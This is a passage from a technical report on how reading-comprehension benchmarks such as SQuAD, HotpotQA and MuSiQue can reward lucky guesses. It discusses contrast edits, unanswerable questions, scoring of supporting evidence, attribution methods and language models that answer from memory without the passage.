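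The other half of the correct answers are suspect but not necessarily all lucky, because the edit may have introduced a new difficulty.

### Small insertions that undo a fact

The same team introduced DICE to deal with part of this problem. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) generated reports of imaginary football matches from templates. In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in a goal from 26 metres away" and Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres. A model asked who scored the farthest goal should name Daniel. In the edited report, Daniel "almost" curled in the goal, which makes Collins the right answer. Other insertions include "couldn't", "was prevented from" and "lacked the nerve to".

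A model trained on Wikipedia passages might fail simply because it has never seen a question about the distance of goals. The researchers therefore added a control version that deletes Daniel's sentence altogether, so that Collins is again the right answer. With C+ as the set of controls answered correctly, their original formula is

DICE = |B+ ∩ I+ ∩ C+| / |B+ ∩ C+|.

In the ten-pair example, suppose the model fails the control in two of the four pairs where it answered only the original correctly, and passes it in the other six pairs where it answered the original correctly. The two pairs with a failed control drop out, and DICE rises from 4/8 to 4/6, or 67%. The control removes failures on questions that the model couldn't handle even without the insertion.

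The team tested twelve model designs, training each on SQuAD, HotpotQA, NewsQA and DROP in turn. Average DICE across 4,200 sets of three versions was 19%, and the best result was 40%. People answered 87% of a sample of 100 edited reports correctly. Larger models did better, and ordinary scores understated the difference. Between the smallest and largest ALBERT models trained on SQuAD, F1 rose from 90.3% to 94.4%, while DICE rose from 10% to 29%.

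### Altered questions that get the old answer

A tester can also leave the passage alone and change the question. For example, *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) describes a passage in which the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. Asked for the fort's new name, BERT-large, trained on SQuAD 2.0, correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model gave the same answer with 99% probability. They call this failure to respond to a meaningful change undersensitivity.

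To look for such cases automatically, they replaced names in a question with other names of the same type, such as one place with another. A replacement counts as a successful attack if the model gives its old answer y with a higher probability than before:

P(y | altered question) > P(y | original question).

The search made up to six replacements per question and considered up to 256 candidates at each step. It succeeded on 54.7% of the questions for which BERT-large had given an answer, and on 34.5% for RoBERTa. Of 100 successful attacks checked by hand, 84% were well-formed questions that had no answer in the passage or needed a different one. Swapping ordinary words for others of the same part of speech succeeded more often, but only 51% of those attacks were valid. Some of the invalid ones were nonsense, and others still had the original answer.

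These rates do not measure how often BERT guesses. The search could try thousands of variants of a question and needed only one to succeed, which raises the same doubt as the search for the shortest question fragment. With a single replacement and 32 candidates, the rate for BERT was 34%. The rates also include questions that BERT had originally answered wrong. Its original answer exactly matched the reference answer for only 56.4% of the successfully attacked questions.

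Welbl and colleagues then trained BERT to decline questions with randomly substituted names. The error rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. Overall F1 stayed at 76.5% because the model got better at declining unanswerable questions, which offset a drop in F1 from 77.1% to 72.2% on answerable ones.

A further experiment connects these failures to the answer-type cue. The researchers trained a smaller BERT only on date questions whose passages, like the Sony one, contain a single date, then tested it on passages with several. It scored 58.2% F1, compared with 81.7% when training and test passages came from the same mixture. Adding unanswerable altered questions to the training data raised the score to 65.6%. Because some date questions now had no answer, training rewarded the model for using the rest of the question.

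### Unanswerable questions as a test for guessing

SQuAD 2.0 applies this idea to the whole benchmark. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write questions that were on a paragraph's subject but that the paragraph could not answer, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty and marked the Act as the plausible answer. A model that only looks for a name of about the right kind will answer with the Act.

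The best system tested reached 85.8% F1 on SQuAD 1.1, but the same design reached only 66.3% when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, declining to answer every question would have scored 48.9%, and people scored 89.5%. When the systems answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the workers' plausible answer about half the time, so they were not choosing spans at random. But people also gave the plausible answer in 46.4% of their wrong answers to unanswerable questions.

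In SQuAD 2.0, a system that answers an unanswerable question has clearly given an answer the passage doesn't support. Its answers to the answerable questions may still include lucky guesses, and the score doesn't separate them from other correct answers, because the benchmark does not systematically pair each answerable question with an unanswerable version.

The new questions also brought new cues. Sen and Saffari found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. Adding a negative word was evidently an easy way for workers to make a question unanswerable. When the researchers negated questions themselves, a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave its original answer only 2% of the time, while models trained on four other datasets did so 48% to 94% of the time. The simpler explanation for the SQuAD 2.0 model's result is that it had learned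 to decline to answer when it saw a negative word, rather than that it alone understood negation.

The cue can also make a model reject answerable questions. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) describes an attack that does this with negation and cut the F1 of three SQuAD 2.0 models by almost 60%. The researchers suspect that these models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and rely mainly on it when deciding whether to answer.

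The wording of the questions alone is only a modest help in spotting unanswerable ones. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), a model given only the question reached 63% accuracy at this task on SQuAD 2.0, where about half the questions are unanswerable. It exceeded 70% on Natural Questions and TyDi QA, where nobody wrote questions to be unanswerable on purpose. Negation is a strong cue, but Rajpurkar and colleagues found it in only 9% of a sample of 100 unanswerable questions. A name missing from the passage may be a more useful cue, but a model given only the question can't detect it.

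### One prompt with two possible worlds

Pairing exposes luck most directly when the two versions look the same to the model. *Why Didn't It Check?* uses such pairs, with small tables instead of passages. In one type of task, a candidate qualifies only if every field in its row is "yes", and one rival's row is missing a value. The prompt defines a missing value as unknown, not "no", and the model can look it up with a single tool call.

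Each prompt has two hidden worlds. In one, the rival fails and only one candidate qualifies, so the correct answer is that candidate. In the other, the rival also qualifies, so the correct answer is that the table does not establish a single winner. A model that names the candidate without looking up the value is right in only one world, so it scores 50% on accuracy but zero on consistency for that pair.

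Of the model's 21 unsupported answers, eleven were right by luck and ten were wrong. The model scored 54 out of 64, or 84%, but only 43 answers, or 67%, were both correct and supported, so luck accounted for 17 points of its accuracy. If the test had included only worlds in which the named candidate was the sole winner, all 21 answers would have counted as correct, and the score would not have shown that they were unsupported.

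A program flagged these answers using only the visible evidence. It tried every permitted value in the missing field and checked whether the right answer changed. If it did, any definite answer given without a lookup was unsupported. This is straightforward for a table with a marked gap, but much harder for an ordinary passage, where nobody has listed the facts that could have been different.

The results come from one setup of the model Qwen3-32B. In a later run with new prompts, 33 of its 512 first responses were unsupported. Most of the prompts that led to these responses failed under only one of two random seeds, so repeating the unchanged prompt would also have exposed many of them. A setup of Gemma 4 looked up the missing value all 512 times.

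### Unfamiliar text or a guess

A model might read the original passage properly and still fail on the edited one because the edit is unlike anything in its training. In one experiment, Jia and Liang had a program search for any ten words to append, regardless of grammar. It produced gibberish full of question words, and the average F1 of four systems fell to 6.7%. A model has little reason to have learned to handle such text. This explanation is less plausible for contrast sets, whose writers tried to stay close to the material in the original test. High human scores on edited text show that the questions are fair, but the questions may still be unfamiliar to the model.

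Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggest training the model briefly on some of the edited examples. If it then does well on both the original and the edited examples, the original training data probably lacked variety. If its scores don't change, the problem is probably the model itself. With Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap between BiDAF's scores on original and edited examples, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. Neither explanation fits this result well. Liu and colleagues think BiDAF had learned that the distracting sentence always comes last.

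Jia and Liang's retraining experiment supports that suspicion. Training BiDAF on raw versions of the distracting sentences raised its F1 on AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%. When the researchers moved the distracting sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%.

Schlegel and colleagues found the same thing with the word "almost" in 2024. Adding football examples to RoBERTa's SQuAD training data raised its DICE score on passages with "almost" inserted to 94%. They then moved the word to where it does not change the answer, as in a goal scored "from almost 25 metres away". The retrained models solved only 0.03% of these cases, because they had learned to avoid any sentence containing "almost". A higher score after retraining is therefore poor evidence that a model could already understand such passages.

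In the 2020 football experiment, 82% of the failures that remained after the control check were the old answer, as if the insertion were not there. If the models had only been confused by strange text, their errors should have been scattered over the passage. Words of the "almost" type appear in 5% of SQuAD's training passages and 22% of NewsQA's. But among 647 training questions with such a word near the answer, the researchers found only one where it affected which answer was right, so training did almost nothing to teach the models to use such words.

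A model can fail this kind of test without having guessed the original answer. A model that ignores "almost" may have compared 26 metres with 23 and correctly named Naomi Daniel, using all the evidence in the unedited report. The original question did not require it to understand "almost". If a model keeps its answer after the two distances are swapped, that is much stronger evidence that the original answer was a guess, because the correct answer depends on those distances.

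## Checking whether the answer rests on the right evidence

Writing good edits for a whole benchmark takes a lot of work. An easier check is to have the system name the evidence for its answer, then mark both the answer and the evidence. The first large evaluations of question answering did this years before SQuAD.

### Right answers from the wrong document

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations for search systems, which added a question-answering track in 1999. *The TREC Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2001) reports that the best systems answered about 70% of the questions that year and about 65% in 2000, when the questions came from real users and were considerably harder.

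A system had to return each answer with a document from a fixed collection. As Lin (2005) points out, the same answer string can then be correct with one document and unsupported with another. According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, for each question in 2000, one assessor labelled the pairs of documents and answers that the systems had returned, about 309 on average, as correct, incorrect or not supported.

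According to NIST's *Question Answering Collections*, each system then received a strict score, which counted unsupported answers as wrong, and a lenient score, which counted them as correct. Systems returned ranked lists, and a question earned 1 point if the first answer was right, 1/2 if the first right answer came second, and so on. Suppose a system's top answer is the right name with an irrelevant document, and its second is the same name with a document that supports it. The question earns 1 point under the lenient rule and 1/2 under the strict one.

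The gap between the two scores measures how much a system gained from correct answers that its cited documents did not support. It does not show how the system found those answers, since it could have correctly extracted an answer from one document and then cited another. The assessors judged only whether the document supported the answer, so they accepted a supported answer even if the document was wrong.

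Distinguishing supported answers from unsupported ones requires a human judge. NIST also provides a script that compares answers with stored text patterns, so that researchers can score new systems without assessors. The script produces only one score because patterns cannot detect unsupported answers. SQuAD's scorer cannot detect them either.

TREC has recently returned to judging support. In the task described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), systems search a large collection and write answers of up to 400 words, with citations for each sentence. An assessor compares each sentence with the first document it cites and records full support (1), partial support (0.5) or no support (0). A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.

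Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has partial support, the second has full support and the third has no citation. Weighted precision averages over the citations, giving (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Weighted recall averages over the sentences, giving (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. A system that cites only when its confidence is high can therefore have high precision and low recall.

Unlike the strict score of 2000, these measures do not require the answer to be right or useful; the track assesses that separately. One request in the track concerned the effects of sport on society, including pay, inclusion, culture and business. One answer included a sentence that called the societal impact of sports "multi-faceted" and listed the same four topics. That sentence was rated as fully supported, though it tells the reader almost nothing.

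### The same words in the wrong place

Even within a single passage, the answer's words may occur more than once, and a scorer that compares strings gives full marks for any occurrence. *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Which composer did pianist Clara Wieck marry in 1840?" The document mentions Robert Schumann six times, but only the fourth mention, which names him as Clara's husband, answers the question. One of the others concerns an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, and another an injury to his hand.

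The answer string had 2.7 matches per question on average in their version of TriviaQA and 4.3 in NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories. The number grows when a system has to retrieve its own text. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 52.1 for WebQuestions, where the researchers retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs per question.

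Repeated strings also cause trouble in training when a dataset supplies only the answer's text and not its position. One common method adds up the probabilities p(z) that the model gives to all the matching mentions z, and minimizes

−log Σ p(z).

A model that gives 0.9 to the *Seinfeld* mention and 0.1 to the husband mention has a sum of 1 and a loss of zero, so training does nothing to correct it. Min and colleagues replaced the sum with a maximum:

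−log max p(z).

Each training step treats the matching mention that the model currently rates most probable as the only right one. This concentrates probability on a single mention, though in the example that mention would be *Seinfeld*. The method relies on the model having learned enough from other questions to rate the right mention highest. Overall, it still raised test F1 on TriviaQA to 67.1%, compared with 65.5% for the sum and 64.9% for always training on the first mention.

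The researchers checked by hand, in samples of 50 questions, whether the model's correct answers rested on the right evidence. On NarrativeQA, 98% of the correct answers came from the right mention. On DROP questions with numerical answers, 92% came from the right calculation. One of the DROP questions asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The right calculation is 40 − 36 = 4, but subtracting a 37-yard field goal from a 41-yard touchdown pass also gives 4.

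Shao and colleagues tried to choose better derivations by training a second model to reconstruct the question from each candidate. A question about field goals should be hard to reconstruct from a calculation about a touchdown pass. Of 50 correct DROP answers from their system, 92% also had the right derivation. They then took 50 questions that three training methods had all answered correctly but with different derivations. Their method had the right derivation for 58% of these questions, compared with 10% for the maximum rule and 30% for a variant of that rule that skips uncertain examples. This sample included only questions where the derivations differed, so the low figures do not apply to correct answers in general.

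Both samples are small, but WikiSQL allows a check on thousands of questions. In this dataset, a model answers a question about a table by writing a database query, and each question has a reference query. Min and colleagues trained a model without the reference queries, and it answered 7,110 of 8,421 questions correctly. For 88.5% of those correct answers, its query was identical to the reference. The other 11.5% include valid alternative queries and cases where the reference was wrong, so fewer than 11.5% of the correct answers came from wrong queries.

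Shao and colleagues also trained on the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the most candidate queries, an average of about 1,555 per question that all return the right answer. With a question-reconstructing model that had not been pretrained, the system answered 67.5% of test questions correctly but matched the reference query on only 24.9%. With a pretrained one, the figures were 68.4% and 48.5%. Queries are not spans and this training set was unusually hard, but the result shows that systems with nearly the same answer accuracy can differ widely in how often they derive the answer correctly.

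### Scores that join the answer and the evidence

Several benchmarks mark the evidence along with the answer. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, have a short passage that is useful for comparing them. It has five sentences:

1. *Hannibal and Scipio* is a play by Thomas Nabbes.
2. The play was first performed in 1635.
3. Thomas Nabbes was born in Worcestershire, where his father farmed.
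4. His father often spoke fondly of his own father.
5. Thomas was educated at Exeter College but left without a degree.

In this example, whose wording is shortened, the question asks where the author of *Hannibal and Scipio* was educated. A careful reader uses sentence 1 to identify the author and sentence 5 to find his college. Suppose a model instead goes straight to sentence 5 because it is the only one containing "educated", answers "Exeter College" and names that sentence as its only evidence.

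HotpotQA multiplies precision by precision and recall by recall. For the answer, both are 1. For the evidence, precision is 1, because the one sentence named is relevant, and recall is 1/2, because the model named only one of the two relevant sentences. Joint precision is therefore 1 × 1 = 1 and joint recall is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, so

joint F1 = 2 × (1 × 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ExpMRC*, compare evidence word by word. They multiply the F1 of the answer by the F1 of the evidence for each question, then average over all questions. In the original wording, sentence 1 has 16 words and sentence 5 has 14. If both sentences together are the reference evidence, naming only sentence 5 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 14/30. The evidence F1 is 0.64, and so is the product. (ExpMRC's own reference evidence is a continuous span, so this example stretches its rules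 a little.)

Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, wanted something finer than whole sentences, because a sentence can contain facts that the answer does not need. In R4C, a system writes a derivation, a list of small facts each made of two things and a relation between them. The reference derivation for the example would be:

- *Hannibal and Scipio*; was written by; Thomas Nabbes
- Thomas Nabbes; was educated at; Exeter College

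The scorer pairs the system's facts with the reference facts in the way that gives the highest total similarity. The similarity of two facts depends on how many letters would have to change to turn one into the other, averaged over the three parts of each fact. Precision is the total similarity divided by the number of facts the system wrote, and recall is the total divided by the number of reference facts. If the reference has two facts and the system writes only the second, in the same words, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. Each question has three reference derivations, and the scorer uses the one that matches best.

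The answer-location score asks only whether the answer lies inside the evidence the model named. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, define it as

I / (A + O),

where A is the total number of answers, I the number inside the named evidence and O the number outside it. Answers outside the evidence count against a system twice, by lowering I and raising O. If 80 of 100 answers are inside and 20 outside, the score is 80/120, or 0.67, not 0.80.

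The table compares the example with two other predictions that give the same answer.

| Evidence named for "Exeter College" | HotpotQA joint F1 | ExpMRC product | R4C derivation F1 | Answer-location score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sentence 5 only | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Sentence 1 only | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 |

HotpotQA and R4C score the last two predictions the same, and ExpMRC gives a slightly higher score to evidence that doesn't contain the answer. The answer-location score separates them, but it gives full marks to the shortcut because Schuff and colleagues designed it to reward evidence that helps a user check the answer. A user who sees only sentence 1 cannot check anything. The score doesn't use the reference answer, so a wrong answer also gets full marks if the predicted evidence contains it. They consider this a strength, because the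 user can see where the model went wrong.

### Results for people and models

Cui and colleagues tested BERT models on new SQuAD-style questions with marked evidence, and on RACE+, a set of English multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives test scores in percent, using F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for RACE+.

| | Answer | Evidence F1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, people | 91.3 | 92.9 | 84.7 |
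| SQuAD, BERT-large plus the sentence containing its answer | 92.3 | 89.6 | 83.6 |
| SQuAD, BERT-large trained to pick evidence | 93.4 | 76.1 | 72.1 |
| RACE+, people | 93.6 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| RACE+, best system | 68.1 | 42.5 | 31.3 |

The human scores are inflated because the annotators already knew the answers when they marked the evidence. On SQuAD, the best system scores within about a point of them. On RACE+, it scores far below them, partly because it gets more answers wrong and partly because the answer is often not a phrase in the passage, so looking for the sentence that contains it doesn't help.

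For R4C, Inoue and colleagues had crowdworkers write derivations for 100 questions and scored them against reference derivations. The crowdworkers reached only 75.6% F1, mainly because they worded relations differently from the references. For example, "is in" and "is located in" mean the same thing but share few letters. The score was 69.0% with one reference derivation instead of three. The researchers did not test a question-answering model, but they gave a simple program the correct supporting sentences, and it scored 55.4% by taking the main verb and a neighbouring phrase from each. A system given those sentences can therefore score fairly high on R4C without reading the question.

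On HotpotQA, Schuff and colleagues retrained a model published in 2019 that predicts an answer and a list of supporting sentences. It scored 63.8% F1 on answers, 79.3% on evidence and 52.5% on the joint measure. Its answer was an exact match on 49.5% of questions, but both the answer and the list were exactly right on only 22.3%. More than half of its exactly right answers came with a list that wasn't exactly right.

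The model's answer-location score was 60.5%. The answer was inside the named evidence in 67.5% of cases and outside it in 11.6%. The remaining answers fell into neither group, as some came from article titles, which HotpotQA never counts as evidence. Answers from titles lower the score even though the model could not have included the titles in its evidence.

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar check on large language models. They asked four models from 2024 to give both an answer and its supporting sentences, then measured the percentage of all questions where the answer was right but the sentences did not exactly match the correct set. They used SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA and a set of children's stories for questions that need one sentence, and HotpotQA, MuSiQue and school exams for questions that need several. To limit the role of memory, they first dropped more than 90% of the candidate questions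 because at least one of two language models could pick out the right answer without the document. The table gives the resulting percentages.

| Model | Right answer, wrong sentence (one needed) | Right answer, wrong sentences (several needed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.3 | 22.5 |

These figures would be higher as shares of the right answers alone, because the table also includes questions that the models got wrong. They are not rates of lucky guessing, though, because a list of evidence with one unnecessary sentence counted as wrong. On questions needing several sentences as evidence, the models named exactly the right set only 37% of the time on average.

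Errors in the reference evidence may also explain some of the disagreement. On one-sentence questions, the models named the wrong sentence about 6.5% of the time, but still gave the right answer in roughly 60% of those cases. That rate would be surprisingly high if the sentences they named had nothing to do with the answer. Three people also checked a sample of the benchmark's questions and unanimously judged only 81% of them valid.

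Xiao and colleagues believe that the models take shortcuts when they cannot find all the supporting sentences. This is plausible for the questions that need several supporting sentences. The models answered those questions better when given the correct sentences, by up to 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, that gain shows only that the models had trouble finding the evidence, not how they answered when they failed to find it.

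### Evidence chosen after the answer

The most serious objection to all these scores is that a system can choose its answer first and look for evidence afterwards. In the best SQuAD system in ExpMRC, BERT picks an answer and a separate program then returns the sentence that contains it. The program would return the same sentence whether BERT had read carefully, followed a cue or guessed, so its near-human score doesn't show how BERT reached the answer.

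When one sentence is enough to answer a question, checking the evidence therefore adds little beyond catching repeated strings. For the same reason, the low rates for one-sentence questions in SCOP are not reassuring. When a question needs several sentences, it is harder to choose the right evidence after guessing the answer, but a model could still find both relevant sentences about Nabbes by matching the title of the play to sentence 1 and "educated" to sentence 5. Trivedi and colleagues tested for this kind of disconnected reasoning, which can occur even when the model's list of evidence is perfect.

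A poor evidence list doesn't prove that the answer was a lucky guess either. The HotpotQA model that Schuff and colleagues retrained has separate parts for predicting the answer and the evidence. The part that predicts the answer may use a relevant sentence that the other part leaves off the list, so an answer can rest on the right evidence even when the list is poor.

To connect the two parts, the researchers built a model that first selects sentences, then blanks out its internal representation of all the others before it looks for an answer. The share of answers outside the named evidence fell from 11.6% to 1.5%, but answer F1 also fell by almost four points. They also tried a training penalty for mismatched answers and evidence, which lowered the share to 6.9%.

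They tested whether the named evidence affected the answer by removing it. Their fact-removal score is

c_rel / (1 + c_irr),

where c_rel is the share of answers that change when the tester removes up to four sentences the model called relevant, and c_irr is the share that change when the tester removes up to four it called irrelevant. For the original model these were 77.1% and 16.4%, giving a score of 66.2%. The first figure is partly automatic, because a model cannot select an answer from a sentence that is no longer there. The second is more informative. In about one case in six, removing sentences that the model had called irrelevant changed its answer.

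Blanking out the unselected sentences lowered this figure only to 13.9%. If the model had ignored those sentences, removing them should not have mattered. Their removal may have changed which sentences the model selected, or information may have leaked between sentences, since the model computes its representation of each one from the surrounding text before it blanks anything out.

The new models produced evidence that was more useful to people. Schuff and colleagues showed 40 participants the answers and evidence for 25 questions, from one of the three models or from the reference data, and asked whether each answer was correct. Participants judged correctly about 9% more often with the blanking model and 11% more often with the penalty model than with the original, although both had lower joint F1 than the original. The answer-location and fact-removal scores each ranked the three models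 in the same order as a ranking by how rarely participants accepted wrong answers. This supports the new scores only weakly, because two random rankings of three models agree one time in six, and the researchers compared many pairs of measures.

### Looking for the words a model relied on

Attribution methods try to avoid the problem of evidence chosen after the answer by estimating how much each input word contributed to it. *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2021) applied one such method, integrated gradients, to four SQuAD models. The method replaces a word's vector with zeros, restores it in small steps, and averages how sensitive the model's output is to the word along the way. Words with a high average count as important. The researchers then removed words from the passage one at a time, starting with the most important, until the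 model's answer was no longer right. They took the removed words as the model's rationale.

One question asks what colour pants the Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The passage mentions "white jerseys with matching white pants", and a string scorer checks only for "white". By this method, Dynamic Coattention Networks seemed to rely on the white jerseys, and BERT's rationale was only the word "pants". If the first result is right, Dynamic Coattention Networks got the correct colour from the wrong clothing, another case of a repeated string.

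For 500 questions, the researchers also asked people to mark the words that lead to the answer. People had marked 94.9% of the words in BERT's rationales, but the rationales included only 17.5% of the words that people marked. Most of the overlap was the answer itself. With the answer's words excluded, the first figure fell to 22.8% and the second to 5.1%. The rationales of Dynamic Coattention Networks included the largest share of the words people marked, at 14.4% with the answer excluded.

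These low figures are not good evidence that the models guessed. Removing the answer from the passage forces an extractive model to change its answer, and the procedure stops as soon as that happens. In one example, the passage describes Marie Curie as the first female recipient of the Nobel Prize, and BERT's rationale is just "Nobel Prize". The people marking rationales were told not to mark only the answer, so the comparison was bound to make BERT's rationale look incomplete.

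Ray Choudhury and colleagues reduced the room for interpretation by writing down the expected reasoning before they examined any model. To decide whether the film *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* came out earlier, a reader has to interpret "earlier" as a comparison of dates, find the two release dates, and pick the film with the earlier date. The researchers then listed the words that should matter for the comparison, here "earlier", and other words in the question that should not.

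They tested five models in two ways. First, they replaced words such as "earlier" with their opposites, which changes the right answer. Then, for questions that a model got right in both versions, they checked whether an attribution method gave significantly more weight to the expected words than to the others. They used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and occlusion. Occlusion hides one word at a time and measures how much the model's score for its answer changes. All figures are percentages.

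| Model | F1, original question | F1, opposite question | Expected words favoured, integrated gradients | Expected words favoured, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 33.8 | 67.0 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 82.2 | 42.0 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 86.3 | 16.3 |

The two methods rank the models differently on how much they rely on the right words. Integrated gradients ranks the smallest model first, although it is the worst at the task, while occlusion ranks it last. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because with either method, randomly chosen groups of words differed significantly only about 5% to 8% of the time. The researchers suspect that integrated gradients does not reliably capture how these models work. Occlusion fits the results of the edited questions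 better, but an attribution method chosen because it agrees with those results is hard to count as separate evidence.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also consider that integrated gradients may be right and that relying on the expected words may itself be a fault. BERT-small gave exactly the right answer on 87% of original questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older", the most common comparison words in its training data, but on only 28% of the others. It may have learned a separate pattern for each familiar word. An attribution method could then correctly identify "earlier" as important, even though the model had not learned to compare dates.

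The researchers then edited the questions again, using opposites that did not appear in the training data. RoBERTa-large's F1 fell from 98.9% to 77.2% and BERT-large's from 93.1% to 68.7%. A person who understands "younger" also understands "more junior", but much of the models' success on the first set of edited questions had depended on familiar words.

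## Language models that already know the answer

Unlike BERT, which can only select words from the passage, a large language model generates its own text, so it can answer "November 2014" to the Sony question even if the passage gives no date. Most benchmark passages come from Wikipedia or news sites, which are also common sources of training text, and the facts in them usually appear in many other places on the web.

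In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured how many SQuAD answers a model could have seen in pre-training. They used nanochat, a family of small language models whose pre-training text, about 97 million web documents, is entirely public. For each of SQuAD's 10,570 development questions, they retrieved up to 100 documents from that text, searched them for the answer string, and had another language model check whether the surrounding words answered the question. The string appeared for 78.9% of questions and passed the check for 70.9%.

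Language models can fail to recall answers that appeared in their training text. Without the passage, the largest nanochat models, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered only 14% to 17% of the questions whose answers were in that text. In all but the smallest models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 training documents as for answers found in one to five.

### Asking without the passage

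The closed-book test gives a model only the question and scores its reply as usual. It is the question-only test from earlier sections, without the substitute passages that span models needed. As with other partial-input tests, a right answer doesn't show that the model ignores the passage when given one.

*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) ran this test on four OLMo models, whose training data is also public. The models answered 2.4% to 5.8% of SQuAD 1.1 questions and 2.8% to 9.3% of HotpotQA questions. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found much higher rates in other models. The table gives some of those models' exact-match scores in percent.

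| Model | HotpotQA, no passages | HotpotQA, with passages | MuSiQue, no passages | MuSiQue, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 69 | 27 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 72 | 17 | 57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 68 | 13 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 60 | 14 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 64 | 12 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 60 | 9 | 23 |

Fang and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue leaks less because it is newer and because its builders joined the steps of each question more tightly. The builders also rejected opening steps that their models could answer without a passage. But MuSiQue is also harder, which lowers scores both with and without passages. GPT-4o's score without passages is 59% of its score with them on HotpotQA and 53% on MuSiQue, so by that measure the two benchmarks leak almost equally for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures are 54% and 30%.

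### Why closed-book rates vary

Some of the difference between the OLMo and GPT-4o figures arises because larger models tend to remember more. The rest comes from differences in the questions, the scoring and the prompt.

Many SQuAD questions make little sense without their paragraph. "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" doesn't specify which Super Bowl, so a model could know the answer for every year and still give the wrong one. HotpotQA questions usually name their subject, and its comparison questions often name both candidate answers, so a model that guesses between them has an even chance of being right.

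The scoring in *LastingBench* also seems looser than SQuAD's. On 2WikiMultihopQA with passages, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 63% exact match but only 23% F1. Under the official rules, F1 can't be lower than exact match, because every exact match earns an F1 of 1. Presumably a long reply counted as a match if it contained the stored answer. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) reports lower exact-match rates for the base version of Qwen3-32B, with 12.4% on HotpotQA's bridge questions and 3.1% on MuSiQue. The HotpotQA rate is lower partly because it excludes comparison questions.

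The prompt affects scores most when it lets the model decline to answer. Wu and colleagues told their models to return "unanswerable" if a question had no answer. On SQuAD 2.0, the four OLMo models then scored 52% to 56% without any passage, roughly 10 to 23 times their rates on SQuAD 1.1. Memory is a poor explanation, because SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions come from SQuAD 1.1. If those questions make up half of the test and a model knows the answers to 6% of them, they add only three points to its score. Nearly all the rest must come from replying "unanswerable" to questions labeled that way, and those replies are not evidence of what the models know.

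Allowing models to reply "Unanswerable" can also hide what they know. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), several models scored near zero on MuSiQue when the researchers removed all the documents, and most of them replied "Unanswerable". The researchers took this as confirmation that the models rely on the documents rather than memory. But a model that declines to answer may still know the answer, and may use it when given documents that make an answer seem appropriate.

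### Right answers from passages that don't settle the question

A passage can also be provided but lack the information needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer. Suppose the question is what country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't refer to the stored answer, so a rater can apply it without knowing it.

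Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rater. It was right on 93% of 115 cases that people had labelled. They then used its verdicts to split HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts. When it judged the context insufficient, leading models still gave the right answer in 35% to 62% of cases. The researchers read such cases and sorted the reasons into eight types. The last column of the table gives the corresponding terms used in this report.

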